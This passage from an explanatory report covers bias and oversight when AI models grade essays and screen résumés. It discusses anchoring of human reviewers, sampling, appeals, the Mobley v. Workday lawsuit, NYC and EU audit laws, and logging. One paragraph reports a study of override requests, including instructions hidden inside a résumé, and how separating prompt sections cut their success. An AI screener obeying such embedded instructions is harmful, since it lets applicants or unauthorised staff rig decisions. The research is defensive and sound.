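Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on teachers. Teachers may be better placed than the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, because they have a rubric and often know the assignment well. But a teacher who treats the machine's score as a starting point will keep some of its error. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay a 6 might see a machine score of 4 and settle on a 5, so the student loses one point instead of two.

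This would also make later accuracy checks understate the machine's error. If the school compares the machine's scores with the reviewed ones, it will find an error of one point when the real error is two.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

A recommendation can affect how people judge even when they make no more mistakes overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two systems in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer, and the other was designed to help people weigh possible answers. Both groups performed equally well, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide, and experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

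Accuracy figures can hide such a shift. Suppose two recruiters each make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions. The first wrongly accepts ten applicants and wrongly rejects ten, while the second wrongly accepts five and wrongly rejects fifteen. Both are 80% accurate, but the second turns away five more good applicants.

#### Scoring first

The most direct protection is to have the reviewer score the text before seeing the machine's score. Software can lock the reviewer's score before showing the machine's. If the two differ by more than, for example, one point, another person can read the text without seeing either score. This takes as long as scoring everything by hand, so an operator that wants to save time can do it for only some texts.

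#### Double-scoring a random sample

The texts that people review should include a random sample, because teachers who check only the grades that look odd will miss the wrong grades that look normal. An employer's sample also has to include rejected applicants, since a recruiter who reads only the shortlist can't see who was left off it.

A school with 2,000 essays could have teachers independently score 100 of them (5%), which is enough for a rough check of overall accuracy. But if a tenth of the students are English learners, the sample will include only about ten of their essays, far fewer than the 125 per group needed to detect a quarter-point gap. The school can sample more essays from small groups, or combine several terms' results if the model and prompt haven't changed.

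#### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An operator can also send cases to a human reviewer when repeated runs give different scores, or when the winner of a comparison depends on the order of the candidates. The reviewer should see the application but not the model's decision. This catches unstable decisions but misses consistent bias. If a grader takes a point off every essay that leaves out articles such as "a" and "the", its scores will be stable and the essays won't be sent for review.

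Telling reviewers about a known bias may help with such cases. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people made fairer parole judgements when they saw visual explanations of the AI's bias while deciding. However, judging parole cases is very different from grading essays, and operators have to measure a bias before they can warn reviewers about it.

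#### Appeals

Students can compare their essay with the rubric and ask for a second opinion, but rejected applicants usually can't, because they don't know how the screener assessed their résumé or who else applied. An operator that offers appeals therefore has to tell people that a model scored them and which criteria it used. The person who hears the appeal should judge the text before reading the model's score or the reasons for it.

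Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but a small number of appeals is poor evidence that the scores are right, because people who are confident or have help are more likely to appeal. An appeals process that favours them could widen the gaps between groups.

Operators also need to control who can overrule a score. Roy and colleagues tested requests to override the screening rules. When the prompt clearly separated the access rules, the evaluation policy and the résumé, the risk from requests by employees without permission fell from about 65% to 1%, and the risk from requests hidden in a résumé fell from about 96% to under 6%.

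### Who answers for a biased result

American employers are responsible for discriminatory hiring whether a person or a program does the screening. Federal law prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, and age for people 40 and over. An employer can be liable without intending to discriminate if a practice excludes a much larger share of one group and the employer can't justify it. This is called disparate impact, and the four-fifths rule is a rough way to spot it.

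These laws don't require an employer to test its screener in advance. If someone complains, selection rates can be used as evidence, and a name-swap test could be too. Using a screener that is inaccurate, or that gives two-column résumés lower scores, doesn't violate discrimination law unless it disadvantages a protected group. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that the government withdrew its guidance on AI and hiring in January 2025, but the laws stayed the same.

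#### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether the company that supplies the software is responsible too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human-resources software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court found that Workday wasn't an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But it found that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

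Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that on 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday later argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants in such cases. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive.

Her next major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not the employer is liable.

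Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software used medical leave and patterns of treatment as proxies for disability. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

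Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's reply of 10 November. The company opposes the larger groups and wants to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them and that employers made the decisions. It also points out that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

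The rulings so far concern a company that sells screening tools. If an employer pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, it is unclear whether the chatbot's developer would count as an agent, since the developer may not know that anyone is using the model to hire. The employer remains responsible in either case.

### What audit and AI laws require

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

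The law requires only this comparison of selection rates, not a name-swap test or any check that the tool prefers better applicants. The comparison doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A bad ratio doesn't by itself require the employer to stop using the tool.

The auditor also does not have to report how uncertain a ratio is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, compare two cases, each with an expected ratio of 0.85. In the case with more variable results, the ratio is over 60% more likely to fall below 0.8. The study also found that 75% of published results on hiring fairness came with no estimate of variability.

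The law's largest gap concerns human review. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's judgement, and Wilson and Caliskan criticise it for letting employers decide whether their own tools qualify. An employer can skip the audit by saying that its recruiters make the final decision, even if they approve nearly everything the tool recommends.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. New York City's consumer department looked at 32 companies and found one that broke the law. When the state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025, auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

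An audit of one employer also can't show whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used one vendor's tool. The tool increased racial bias and repeatedly rejected the same applicants.

#### The European Union

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate job candidates or evaluate what students have learned, so it covers both résumé screeners and essay graders. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must examine their training data for bias, test accuracy and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Schools and employers must assign competent reviewers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is used to evaluate them.

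The Act requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that awareness alone offers little protection. The Act doesn't prescribe a name-swap test, a subgroup comparison or a maximum gap, so a provider could examine its data thoroughly and still miss a penalty for slang or a preference for AI-written text. An employer or school that uses a general-purpose model for one of these high-risk purposes can count as the provider under the Act, with all of a provider's duties.

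The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

#### US states

Several states have added rules on hiring:

| State | Main rule | Tests required | What may go unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups | None specified | Other proxies, unless someone complains |
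| California | Since October 2025, rules apply state discrimination law to automated tools and require four years of records | None, but testing can help an employer's defence | Poor accuracy that affects everyone |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills | None specified in that provision | Any bias that no one has challenged |
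| Colorado | A 2024 law called for notice, appeals and yearly assessments | An assessment of discrimination risk, with no fixed measure | Depends on what the employer chooses to assess |

Colorado's legislators postponed their law's effective date to June 2026, so employers there should check its current form. Testing is useful even where state law doesn't mention it, because an employer that never measured its screener's selection rates will find it hard to defend them.

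American students have less protection. A civil rights law bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can sue under it only over intentional discrimination. A student would therefore find it hard to sue successfully over a grader that marks down a dialect without anyone intending it.

### What to log and when to retest

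Much of the argument over Workday's age group is about whether its software scored a particular applicant at all. Good records would answer that. For each essay or application, an operator should keep:

- the model's exact version and settings, and the full prompt
- the text the model received, after any redaction or extraction from a file
- the complete reply, as well as the score that software read from it
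- any calibration and the cutoff
- the reviewer's score, whether it came before the machine's, and the reason for any change
- the final decision and the result of any appeal

Keeping a model's complete reply matters because software can misread it. For *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with statements about the workplace in twelve languages. Their program wrongly recorded 4.92% of the replies as neutral, all of them disagreements written in languages such as Russian and Arabic. Because the researchers stored the raw replies, they could trace and correct an error like this. A grader for multilingual classes could fail in the same way.

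To compare groups, an operator also needs to know who belongs to each. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. As far as privacy law allows, employers can ask applicants to provide this information voluntarily, and can store it where neither the model nor the recruiter has access to it.

A fixed set of test documents makes retesting cheaper. A school could keep 100 essays with independent human scores, and an employer could keep name-swapped pairs and pairs with a known better candidate. They should run the set again whenever:

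- the developer updates or withdraws the model
- someone changes the prompt, the rubric, the examples, the answer format or the cutoff
- an earlier step changes, such as retrieval or text extraction
- the screener gets a new kind of job, or the grader a new kind of assignment or student
- the random sample or the appeals turn up an unexpected pattern

Running the set every few months is also worthwhile, even when nothing seems to have changed, because a commercial service can change without the operator noticing. A fixed set gradually becomes less representative, so some of the documents should be new each time.
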